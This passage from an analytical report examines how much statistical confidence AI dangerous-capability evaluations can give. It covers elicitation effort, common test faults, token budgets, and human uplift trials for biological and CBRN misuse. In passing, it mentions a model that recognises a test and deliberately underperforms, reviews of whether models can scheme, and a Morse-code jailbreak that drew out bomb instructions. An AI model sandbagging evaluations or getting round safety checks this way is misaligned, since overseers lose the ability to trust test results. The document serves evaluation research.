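A looser version of the argument relies on difficulty instead of necessity. If a model that fails shorter tasks always fails longer ones too, then 59 failed short tasks would lower METR's 45 per cent limit for very long tasks to 5 per cent. This works only for models weak enough to fail the short tasks, and only if models find the same things hard that people do. A language model can recall an obscure protocol and still fail to navigate a file system. On GAIA, GPT-4o scored 22.7 per cent on the easiest level and 23.2 per cent on the middle one, which needs more steps and more tools. The samples are small enough that the easiest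 level may still be somewhat easier for it, but the difficulty labels clearly didn't predict much. Before treating failures on easy tasks as evidence about hard ones, evaluators should first check, with models that succeed at some of both, that models rarely succeed on the hard tasks without succeeding on the easy ones.

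## Whether a failed attempt reflects a real inability

A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability or because the evaluators didn't bring the ability out. They may have written a poor prompt, supplied the wrong tools or cut the run short. The binomial formula uses only the number of attempts and successes, so it gives the same result in either case.

### The lower-bound objection

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can't establish an upper limit on a model's capabilities. They see no principled way to tell whether evaluators have elicited the model's best performance. More training, better tools or a new way of interacting with the model could let it succeed at tasks it had failed. A model with some skill at each part of a dangerous task might also learn the rest while working on it.

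Project Naptime's better tools raised one model's score from 5 to 71 per cent at the first attempt, and to 100 per cent when it could try several times. Suppose evaluators had recorded five successes in 100 attempts with the original tools. The upper bound on the success rate would have been about 10 per cent, and more attempts with the same tools would only have moved it closer to 5 per cent.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability". It mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions when asked in Morse code, a flaw that researchers discovered only after the system's release. A test in plain English could easily have missed this.

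*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model was unable to scheme (work secretly against its developers). The reviewers counter that observing a model's behavior, without access to its inner workings, can't by itself give enough assurance for a high-stakes release. When Anthropic (2026) revised its safety policy in February, it said the science of evaluation wasn't developed enough to give "dispositive answers" on whether some models had passed its thresholds. Its models now pass most quick biology tests, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but those results don't show that the risk is high.

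### Clearance for a stated effort

Evaluators can reply that a clearance covers only the tools, token budget and expert effort it states. A better method discovered next year wouldn't make such a clearance false, but would make it less useful, because the release decision depends on whether attackers will put in more effort than the evaluators did.

Barnett and Thiergart accept in principle that evaluators can assess the risk of people misusing a model, if evaluators are better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. They might be better because they can fine-tune the model or use a version without safety training. Evaluators lose this advantage if attackers steal or download the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Evaluators can probably outdo amateurs, but perhaps not a state whose abilities are secret. Barnett and Thiergart think it extremely likely that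 current evaluations fall short of the standard.

There is some disagreement about how much effort should go into elicitation, the work of bringing out a model's best performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* says the effort should be comparable to what a motivated bad actor would make. It says that going further would likely be too conservative, but leaves the right amount as an open question because there will always be some way to improve performance.

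It seems insufficient for evaluators to match the skill and resources of one attacker if there are many. Suppose ten attackers work separately, each as skilled and well equipped as the evaluators. If all eleven parties are equally likely to find the best method, there is a ten-in-eleven chance that one of the attackers finds it. The evaluators would need to do considerably more work than any single attacker to be confident of doing better than all ten.

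Outsiders can judge the effort only if evaluators record it. Goemans and colleagues recommend documenting the elicitation process and having independent reviewers examine the report and the transcripts. Fine-tuning helps show that the effort was serious, but better training examples might still have produced better results. Developers' policies are less specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives one policy half marks because the policy doesn't relate its methods to the effort attackers might make.

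Reporting how hard testers tried to elicit a capability doesn't help much with a model that acts on its own, because the model may use abilities that no human tester managed to bring out. It also doesn't help if the test itself is broken.

### The limit that a common fault imposes

A model could fail every attempt even if it has the capability under test. A scoring program might reject correct answers, or a network setting might block the model's tools. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) mentions refusals, CAPTCHAs (puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors) and infrastructure failures as obstacles unrelated to the capability.

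Let h be the probability that the set-up has a fault that hides the capability in every attempt. If the model would succeed at rate p in a working set-up, the probability of n straight failures is

h + (1 − h) · (1 − p)ⁿ

More attempts shrink the second term towards zero, but h stays the same. If the model has no capability at all, n failures are certain. The Bayes factor for absence, which compares these two probabilities, is therefore

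1 / [h + (1 − h) · (1 − p)ⁿ] ≤ 1/h

If h is 5 per cent, the Bayes factor can't exceed 20, however many attempts the evaluators make. Someone who started with even odds would still give the capability at least a 1 in 21 chance (about 4.8 per cent) of being present. The table gives this probability for a capability that would succeed in 5 per cent of attempts in a working set-up.

| Chance of a common fault (h) | After 20 failures | After 59 | After 300 | Lowest possible |
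|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 4.6% | 0.00002% | 0% |
| 1% | 27% | 5.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 28% | 8.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 20% | 33% | 19% | 17% | 17% |

Common faults matter little in a small test, where chance is the main problem, but they soon limit how much a large one can show. They also raise the ordinary false-clearance risk. When h, the probability of a common fault, is 5 per cent, the risk in the 59-failure test doubles from 4.8 to 9.6 per cent, and no number of attempts can bring it below 5 per cent. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers a false clearance 100 times as bad as a delay needs a Bayes factor of 100, which requires h to be below 1 per cent.

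*Too good to be true* (Gunn et al., 2016) derives a similar limit for police identity parades. In its example, witnesses pick out a guilty suspect 52 per cent of the time and an innocent one 13 per cent of the time, but in a badly run parade they pick the suspect 90 per cent of the time, guilty or not. If 1 per cent of parades are badly run and the odds of guilt start even, no number of unanimous witnesses can establish guilt with 95 per cent certainty. Beyond a certain point, each additional witness who agrees lowers the probability of guilt, because perfect agreement suggests a badly run parade.

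A long run of failures can also suggest a faulty test if even a harmless model should succeed occasionally. Suppose evaluators compare a harmless success rate of 1 per cent with a threshold of 5 per cent, and h is again 5 per cent. The Bayes factor in favour of the harmless rate peaks at about 7.3 after 88 failures, then falls to 1.9 after 300. In a working set-up, even the harmless model would fail 300 times in a row only 5 per cent of the time, so the evaluators should suspect a fault.

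The best way past the limit is to build a second set-up. If h, the chance that a set-up's faults hide every success, is 5 per cent, 118 failures in one set-up give a Bayes factor of 19 for complete absence against a 5 per cent success rate. If evaluators instead record 59 failures in each of two set-ups with independent faults, the factor is 108. The gain depends on that independence. If both set-ups use the same scoring program and it has a 1 per cent chance of hiding every success, the factor can't exceed 100.

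Evaluators rarely know h. If they examined a random sample of 59 set-ups of the same kind and found no common fault in any, they could bound h at 5 per cent. They can also lower h by watching runs and clearing obstacles by hand, but *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* notes that this is impractical across hundreds of tasks. A small, closely watched test may therefore usefully supplement a large automated one.

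A more general version of this limit applies to all risk assessment. *Probing the Improbable* (2008), which examines the risks of particle physics experiments, points out that any scientific assessment gives the probability of a hazard assuming that its main argument is correct. A calculated failure rate of one in a million gives little assurance if there is a 1 per cent chance that the calculation is wrong.

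### Positive controls

To find faults, evaluators can run a *positive control*, a model known to have the capability, through the same test. A control that normally succeeds half the time would fail ten attempts in a row only 0.1 per cent of the time, so ten failures would strongly suggest that something is broken. One success rules out any fault that would stop every model. If h is 5 per cent and such faults account for half of it, that success lowers h to about 2.6 per cent and raises the limit on the Bayes factor from 20 to 39.

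The remaining faults affect only the model under test. It may need a different tool format or a larger budget, or it may refuse requests that the control accepts. A very strong control can also get around problems, such as a misleading error message, that would defeat a model just above the threshold. A control close to the threshold would be more representative, but if it succeeds only 5 per cent of the time, evaluators need 59 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success.

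For a new capability, there may be no capable model to use as a control. When GPT-5.6 Sol failed on AISI's Zero Energy range, it would have been hard to show that any model could finish it. The two newer models later did, so the range was solvable, and if AISI used the same set-up, Sol's failures can't be due to a fault that would stop every model. Where no capable model exists, a human expert can show that a task is possible, but not that the model's prompt and tools work.

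Kaur says that laboratories routinely build reference models with known capabilities but almost never report how often their tests detect those capabilities. Even a reported detection rate may be too optimistic, because a capability is harder to detect in a model that recognises the test and deliberately underperforms than in a control that performs as well as it can.

### How much a clean trial is worth

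From q₁ and q₀, the rates at which a campaign of attacks succeeds against dangerous and acceptable models, Kaur also calculates how many bits of evidence one clean trial (a campaign without a success) provides:

bits per trial = |log₂[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]|

Each bit halves the odds that the model is dangerous. One clean trial provides 3.17 bits when q₁ is 90 per cent and q₀ is 10 per cent. If q₀ is instead 85 per cent, five clean trials together provide only 2.92 bits. Kaur chose these percentages to show how the formula works, and they are not measurements of any real test.

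Evaluators need to estimate both rates, and small samples can make the result very uncertain. Suppose a procedure succeeds in nine of ten campaigns against capable models and one of ten against acceptable ones. The estimates are 90 per cent for q₁ and 10 per cent for q₀, but the one-sided 95 per cent limits are 61 and 39 per cent. At those limits, a clean campaign provides 0.62 bits of evidence, about a fifth of the value calculated from the estimates. Kaur considers q₀ harder to estimate, since evaluators must first know that a model is acceptable. If they can put only an upper bound on q₀, they should use it, because it gives the lowest value for the evidence.

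The bits from separate trials add up only if the trials are independent. Five clean trials at 90 and 10 per cent would give 15.85 bits, which cuts the odds by a factor of about 59,000. But if those rates apply only when the set-up works, and one fault has a 5 per cent chance of affecting all five trials, the total is 3.6 bits, which cuts the odds by a factor of about 12. Using a different expert for each campaign wouldn't help if they all used the same broken tool.

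### Failures at a small budget

A token budget that is too small can make every attempt fail for the same reason. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model could finish the cyber range The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. Claude Mythos Preview finished it with a larger budget, but might well have failed a thousand attempts at 2.5 million tokens each.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI studied the problem more broadly in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks, with far more tokens than most evaluators allow. The models could summarise their earlier work when they ran short of memory, and could submit up to 999 answers. Each model made five runs per task with feedback on whether each answer was correct, and five without.

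| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
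| HealthBench (clinical reasoning) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve tasks. The usual token budgets in software engineering were already large, so the small gains there don't show that tokens are unimportant. HealthBench scores, by contrast, levelled off within a small budget.

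The study also used earlier AISI data on 71 hacking puzzles, with a cap of 50 million tokens per run. All ten models were still improving at the cap. AISI reports that models solved about 8 per cent of its cyber tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. With 2.5 million tokens, the best models had an 80 per cent success rate on tasks that take a human roughly 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same success rate on tasks that take roughly 14 hours. Evaluators who ruled out eight-hour tasks after testing with the smaller budget could therefore be badly wrong about what an attacker with the larger budget could do.

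AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. It says a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30 per cent of the time with 50 million. Twenty straight failures would be unsurprising with the smaller budget but almost impossible with the larger one. AISI cautions that its samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely and that the result may not apply outside cyber tasks.

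Evaluators can check whether a token budget is large enough by seeing whether the success rate is still rising when the runs end. McFadyen and colleagues treat the curve of success rate against tokens as nearly flat if, at the rate of improvement over the last doubling of tokens, a tenfold increase would add less than one percentage point to the success rate. This check doesn't work when every attempt fails, because the curve is flat at zero whether the model lacks the capability or needs slightly more tokens to succeed. Evaluators then need other evidence, such as how many tokens a positive control uses or whether the model was still passing new milestones when its budget ran out.

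Evaluators should also record why each run ended. When models received no feedback on TerminalBench, 34 per cent of runs exhausted the budget. On FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, at least 92 per cent ended because the model kept giving essentially the same answer. A run that exhausts its budget gives little evidence of what would have happened if it had continued. Repeated answers suggest that more tokens alone wouldn't have helped, though a hint or a better tool might have.

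Feedback can matter as much as budget. In a study by McFadyen and colleagues, repeated submissions raised success on Humanity's Last Exam by 25.2 points when models learned whether each answer was correct, and by 9.3 when they didn't. An attacker who can test an exploit on a private copy of the software gets the same kind of feedback, so evaluators who allow only one submission are testing a weaker attacker. Even the study's scores probably underestimate what the models can do, because the researchers deliberately used simple methods and one general set of tools.

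A task's length is a rough guide to the token budget it needs. Across 78 AISI hacking tasks and 211 METR software tasks, AISI found that the fewest tokens used in a successful run rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human would need. Token use varied a lot around this trend, so evaluators should allow well above the average. This becomes very expensive for the longest tasks. AISI cites a test by the research group Epoch in which a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress on rebuilding software, a task that would take an engineer weeks. At that budget, 59 attempts would use up to 59 billion tokens.

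## Trials with human participants

Some dangerous capabilities depend on both the model and the person using it. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, for example, concerns whether a model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make a weapon. Evaluators can't measure this by running the model alone, because a novice may misread a correct protocol, or might have found the same protocol in a textbook. They need to measure *uplift*, which is how much more people achieve with the model's help than with ordinary tools such as a search engine.

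A person can learn a laboratory technique for the first time only once, so researchers recruit novices and randomly assign each one to work with or without the model. If participants chose, the most motivated might all choose the model, and the effect of their motivation would be mistaken for uplift. The control group can normally use the internet, which Anthropic describes as the most easily accessible alternative.

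Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend reporting uplift as the assisted group's performance divided by the control group's. If nobody in the control group succeeds, this ratio is infinite, and they treat that as a sign that the model has made something newly possible. But it can also happen by chance, since a control group of ten people with a true success rate of 5 per cent will have no successes 60 per cent of the time. The difference between the two success rates doesn't have this problem, so it is the safer basis for planning a trial.

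### Ruling out a harmful uplift

Most uplift trials start by assuming that the model gives no help. To clear a model, researchers have to reverse the hypotheses, as in any other capability test. Medical researchers call the equivalent design a *non-inferiority test*, because they use it to show that a new drug is not worse than the old one by more than a stated *margin*. For a model, "worse" means more helpful to an attacker. If p₁ is the success rate with the model, p₂ the rate without it and Δ the margin, the hypotheses are

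- Null hypothesis: p₁ − p₂ ≥ Δ, the uplift is harmful.
- Alternative hypothesis: p₁ − p₂ < Δ.

The researchers clear the model if the upper confidence limit for p₁ − p₂ is below Δ. With a 5 per cent risk of false clearance and an 80 per cent chance of clearing a model that gives no uplift, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / Δ²

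where p₁ = p₂. For a clearing probability of 95 per cent, 0.842 becomes 1.645.

| Success rate without the model | Margin | People per group, 80% clearing probability | 95% clearing probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 points (a doubling) | 50 | 87 |
| 10% | 10 points (a doubling) | 112 | 195 |
| 5% | 5 points (a doubling) | 235 | 412 |
| 5% | 2.5 points | 940 | 1,645 |
| 1% | 1 point (a doubling) | 1,225 | 2,143 |

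Halving the margin quadruples the number of people needed. A doubling of the success rate is also much harder to rule out when few people succeed unaided, which is likely in any realistic test of making a pathogen. These figures assume that the model gives no help. If it raises the success rate from 5 to 6 per cent, the trial needs 402 people per group, rather than 235, to have an 80 per cent chance of ruling out a 5-point rise.

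Even a margin of 5 percentage points is generous. If twenty groups of novices each tried to make a pathogen, a 5-point rise in the success rate would mean one more success on average.

Vaccaro and colleagues want trials to have at least a 95 per cent chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern. That matters most in a conventional trial, where people may read "no significant difference" as clearance. A non-inferiority test already holds the risk of false clearance at 5 per cent, however few people take part. Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend following up non-significant results with equivalence tests, which check that an effect lies between a lower and an upper limit. Only the upper limit matters for safety, because a model that makes attackers less effective is not a safety concern.

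*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which grew out of a pilot study, argues by contrast that formal hypothesis testing doesn't make sense for uplift studies. It says these studies should describe how a model changes people's behaviour, because regulators don't currently need a single go or no-go answer. That is a reasonable aim for a pilot, but a developer deciding whether to release a model without extra safeguards does need a go or no-go answer, and a detailed description of ten people's behaviour won't show how much uplift remains possible.

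### The 2025 laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial of 153 people that CSIS cites, which is the largest public test of uplift in a physical biology laboratory. The researchers recruited people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions on harmless tasks that together imitate the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They could try each task as often as they liked, and the staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

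The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with the models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The one-sided test for a benefit gave a p-value of 0.759. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

This result neither shows nor rules out that the models doubled the success rate. A method similar to the one used for that interval gives a one-sided upper limit, at 5 per cent risk, of about 2.2 for the ratio of success rates. The limit on the rise is about 5.4 percentage points. The textbook normal approximation gives 4.9, which would just pass a 5-point margin, so researchers should fix the method in advance too. One more success in the assisted group would have raised the limit from 5.4 to about 7 points. With a 5 per cent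 base rate, a trial of this size has only about a 40 per cent chance of ruling out a 5-point rise when the model gives no help.

Hong and colleagues planned their trial around pilot work, which suggested that 18.8 per cent of the control group and 40.4 per cent of the assisted group would complete the sequence. About 75 people per group would have given them a 90 per cent chance of detecting that difference. Experts and experienced forecasters expected 12 per cent of the control group and 27 per cent of the assisted group to complete it. The work turned out to be much harder than the pilot or the forecasts had suggested. At the control group's actual rate, the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

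The results for individual tasks look somewhat more worrying. The assisted group did better on four of the five, most clearly in cell culture, where 68.8 per cent succeeded compared with 55.3 per cent of the control group (p = 0.059). They also reached that goal about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the assisted group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

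After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model. They estimated that help from the AI models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes both no effect and a doubling. If the posterior is roughly lognormal, which fits the published figures, the probability of at least a doubling is about 13 per cent, too high for a clearance at the 5 per cent level. Modest gains could also compound over a whole plot. If three independent steps each became 1.42 times as likely to succeed, success at all three would become 2.9 times as likely. This trial shows no sign of such compounding, though, since the Bayesian estimate for the core sequence was only 1.32.

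### Sloppiness looks like safety

In a trial that looks for a benefit, careless work usually hides the benefit, so researchers have a strong reason to be careful. In a non-inferiority test, anything that makes the two groups more alike helps the model pass. This can happen when participants drop out, ignore the model, or secretly use one while in the control group.

In the laboratory trial, the result depended on how dropouts were handled. Twenty-five people left early or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them as not completing the work. In that analysis, the gap between the groups in cell culture was 13.5 percentage points. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, it was 17.2 points and statistically significant. However, the second figure could be biased, because the people who stay may differ between the groups. A sensible rule is to clear a model only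 if it passes both analyses.

Using the model little or badly has the same effect. All participants had received four hours of training, but two-fifths of the assisted group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, and some hardly used the models at all. Hong and colleagues found that heavier users did no better in cell culture, so it isn't clear that more use would have helped. But a determined attacker might learn to use a model better than these participants did. A third group with a human expert's help could act as a positive control to check whether the trial can detect uplift.

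### Whether the result applies to newer models

Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as an estimate of the worst case, partly because models and people's skill with them keep improving. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans give a more specific reason in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026). With colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND, they reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks from the DNA assembly task.

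The original analysis counted 56 people in the assisted group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them (21 per cent) made both of the required DNA constructs, so inexperience with lab work seemed to be the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong fragments, and then used those instead. By their last attempt, only 29 people were using a combination and method that could have worked, and the 12 who succeeded were 41 per cent of that group.

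Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models made several important mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and performed worse on poorly written prompts. If a better model had given the right design to all 60 people who requested materials, and 41 per cent of them had then succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, since the novices who found the right design may also have been better at lab work, but better advice alone might roughly double success on this task.

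Tests without human participants also suggest that the 2025 result is out of date. A leading model in 2025 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on a troubleshooting test, and SecureBio has since reported that a pre-release model outperformed all of them. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real-world risks. These tests don't measure uplift in a laboratory, but they make the mid-2025 trial weak evidence for clearing a current model.

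### Trials on paper and on computers

Trials without laboratory work are cheaper, and some find much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. People with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the participants weren't using them as well as they could have. The design was less strict than in the laboratory trial. Ten participants alternated between working with and without models in a fixed order, and a stronger model became available halfway through, though few people used it.

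The two trials are compatible. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that covers both, concludes that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical work. A clearance based on laboratory work therefore shouldn't extend to designing sequences or planning, and a large effect on digital tasks doesn't prove that novices can make a virus.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) describes a trial in which participants planned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. The researchers set minimum and maximum levels of education for participants and defined the criteria for uplift beforehand. One group planned with the model, a second planned without it, and a third planned without it on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second.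 Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. The researchers confirmed material uplift only for radiological attacks.

That finding doesn't show that the model lacks dangerous capabilities in the other three domains. Gupta and colleagues count uplift as material only if it is both statistically significant and large enough to matter, so the burden of proof is on whoever suspects danger. The design also can't separate the model's help with revising from the benefit of a second day's work, because nobody revised a plan without the model. This flaw exaggerates uplift, which is the safer kind of error.

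### A developer's trial with a stated limit

Developers seldom run trials with human participants. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic. Vaccaro and colleagues list earlier studies by other companies. One of these, by OpenAI, had 100 participants and found a ratio of 1.15, which was not statistically significant.

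In Anthropic's trial for Claude Opus 4, which was released in May 2025, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. They used either the internet alone or the internet and a model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Under the thresholds Anthropic published, the risk was acceptable if uplift was no more than 2.8 times, and significantly higher if it was 5 times or more.

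| Group | Average score | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Opus 4's ratio was below the 2.8 limit, but Anthropic decided that it was too close to rule out the danger and released the model with stronger protections. It cleared Sonnet 4. A non-inferiority test supports the first decision, since the upper confidence limit would have had to be below 2.8. Anthropic's account of the trial gives no interval for the ratio and doesn't explain what the ± figures are. If they are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the upper limits are about 3.7 for Opus 4 and 2.5 for Sonnet 4. If they are 95 per cent margins of error, the limits are about 4.8 and 3.2. Sonnet 4's trial result would therefore count as a clearance under the first reading but not the second. (Anthropic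 also had other evidence on Sonnet 4, including expert red-teaming.)

This trial could not have shown the fivefold uplift that Anthropic set as the upper threshold and considered dangerous. The control group averaged 25 per cent, so even a perfect score in the assisted group would have been only a fourfold uplift. To test for a fivefold uplift, a trial needs a control group that averages at most 20 per cent.

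Changing the grading rubric also changed the measured uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues list an uplift of 2.1 for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, taken from that model's system card. In the Opus 4 card, Anthropic puts it at 1.53 under Deloitte's updated rubric. The difference is more than half the distance between no uplift and the lower score, and a confidence interval based on nine people's scores wouldn't account for it.

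Anthropic later measured uplift on a virus reconstruction task and reported ratios of 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 1.82 for Opus 4, but Vaccaro and colleagues could not find the study's design or number of participants. In 2026, Anthropic has relied more on expert exercises and comparisons with earlier models. In May, for example, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. This shift makes some sense, because Anthropic already treats its leading models as having CB-1 and another trial with novices would be unlikely to change its safeguards, but a developer whose model is near the CB-1 threshold still needs such a trial.

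### Interim looks when people and models are expensive

Each participant in a laboratory trial needs weeks of pay and laboratory space, so stopping early should be more valuable than in an automated test. How much it saves depends on whether participants enrol together or in stages. Hong and colleagues randomised all 153 participants in a single batch, so an interim analysis in the fourth week could have saved half the sessions but none of the recruitment. It would also have come before most participants had time to finish the hardest tasks.

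Recruiting in batches makes interim looks more useful. Suppose a trial has 235 people per group and a 5-point margin. If 12 people in the control group succeed, the trial can clear the model only if at most 15 people in the assisted group succeed. Suppose also that when half the participants have finished, 12 assisted participants and six in the control group have succeeded. Even if the model gives no help, the full trial would then have only about a one in five chance of clearing it. The researchers could reasonably stop for futility and spare more than 230 people eight weeks of work, provided they report the result as unresolved.

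Running three batches of about 157 people, at eight weeks each, would take 24 weeks, and new models would be released in the meantime. This happened even in the single batch run by Hong and colleagues, who added GPT-5 on day 28 of 39 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. Adding models keeps a trial realistic, but the result then averages over different models. If an old model gives no uplift and a new one used by the last third of participants gives 6 points, the average is 2 points, which is well within a 5-point margin even though the new model exceeds it. To clear a model, it is better to use the same one throughout the trial and make the claim about that model only.

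Education researchers also have to test products that keep changing. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) proposes running a series of small randomised trials and combining their results to show the average effect and how much it varies. In a capability test, the average would give too much weight to old models if uplift is rising, so the most recent trials should count for more. But each trial is too small to rule out much by itself.

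Reusing the control group reduces the number of new participants more. If researchers had results from 940 people working with the internet alone, each new model would need only 135 assisted participants to rule out a 5-point rise from 5 per cent, instead of 235 in each of two new groups. However, the old control group must remain comparable, which is doubtful when new recruits have more laboratory experience or when the outcome or grading changes.

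Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, using a formula fitted to past trials, and running human trials only as spot checks or when the predicted uplift exceeds a set limit. Their table contains only nine uplift ratios for fitting the formula. These come from five studies that used different tasks and grading, and some of those studies didn't report how many people took part.

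## What an evaluation costs and how to get more from each attempt

Most capability tests have no human participants, and an automated attempt costs very little compared with eight weeks of laboratory work. AISI reports that hacking runs limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. The expense comes from repeating such runs often enough to support a conclusion that the model lacks the capability, and from building tasks, scoring results and paying experts to check them.

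### Where the money goes

Ruling out a 5 per cent success rate takes 59 straight failures, which cost $590 at $10 an attempt. Ruling out 0.1 per cent takes 2,995, which cost about $30,000. Irregular, AISI's partner in that study, allowed 1,000 turns per attempt. It paid less than $1 on average for its easier challenges, up to $20 for most of the hard ones and nearly $100 for a few. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. If 50 million tokens cost $60, an attempt that uses a billion costs $1,200, and 59 such attempts cost about $71,000.

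AISI's $10 average is surprisingly low, since even 2.5 million tokens would cost between $20 and $100 at Claude Mythos 5.2's list prices. This is probably partly because an agent sends its growing history back to the model at every step, and providers charge much less for text the model has already processed. *SecProbe* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents that build hacking tasks, lists GPT-5.6-Luna's price as $0.20 per million tokens of new input and $0.02 for repeated input. Attackers get the same discount. With $10,000, an attacker can make a thousand tries at $10 each instead of a hundred at $100 each, which lowers the threshold rate about tenfold.

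The cost of building a task varies even more. *SecProbe* puts it at about $0.64 in model fees. It estimates that running 353 tasks once on nine models, with two agent programs each, costs $5,000, or about $0.79 for each of the 6,354 attempts. A new task therefore costs less than a new attempt. The $0.64 excludes the work of designing the system, and a cyber range that specialists build by hand presumably costs thousands of times as much.

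Scoring costs almost nothing when a script can check whether the agent reached a hidden file, but scoring long written answers can be expensive. *LongSearchEval* (2026), a test of web research, budgets $1,812 for collecting the runs and $1,131, or 38 per cent of the total, for judging them. The judging budget covers writing the marking criteria, checking sources, and paying for two AI judges and an arbiter.

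Having experts read transcripts can easily cost more than the tokens. If a specialist on $100 an hour spends half an hour on each transcript, the cost of a $10 attempt rises to $60. AISI increasingly analyses transcripts as well as pass rates, partly because bugs can stop an agent from solving a task.

Evaluators may also run out of time before money. In *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, estimates that automated benchmarks take days. It estimates that testing whether a model near a threshold has a skill that attackers lack takes a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if the first results are worrying. The Forum suggests running full simulations, such as laboratory trials with novices, periodically because they take too many resources to repeat for every model.

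A single long attempt can use up much of that time. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) allows up to two hours per task. At that length, 59 attempts run one after another would take almost five days, and 299 would take about 25 days. Running them in parallel avoids the delay but loses most of the saving from stopping early.

### How long to let each attempt run

Evaluators can use one set of runs, capped at the highest budget, to find a model's success rate at that budget and every lower one. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, caps the cost of each run and records spending. A run that succeeds after $7 counts as a success under an $8 cap and a failure under a $5 cap. The method works because the agents don't know their budget. An agent that knew it had only $5 might work differently from the start.

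Irregular proposes measuring *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost is high at small budgets, where few attempts succeed, then falls, and eventually rises again as agents spend money on runs that have already gone wrong. Its lowest point is what an efficient attacker would pay per success, and the budget at that point is a sensible guide to how long to let attempts run. But evaluators can find that point only if some attempts succeed.

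If every attempt fails, evaluators can still calculate a lower limit on the average cost per success by dividing the cost of an attempt by the upper limit on the success rate. Fifty-nine failures at $10 each show only that a success would cost an attacker at least $200 on average, which is too little to deter one. To show that a success costs at least $10,000, evaluators would need to rule out success rates above 0.1 per cent.

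### How many attempts to make at each task

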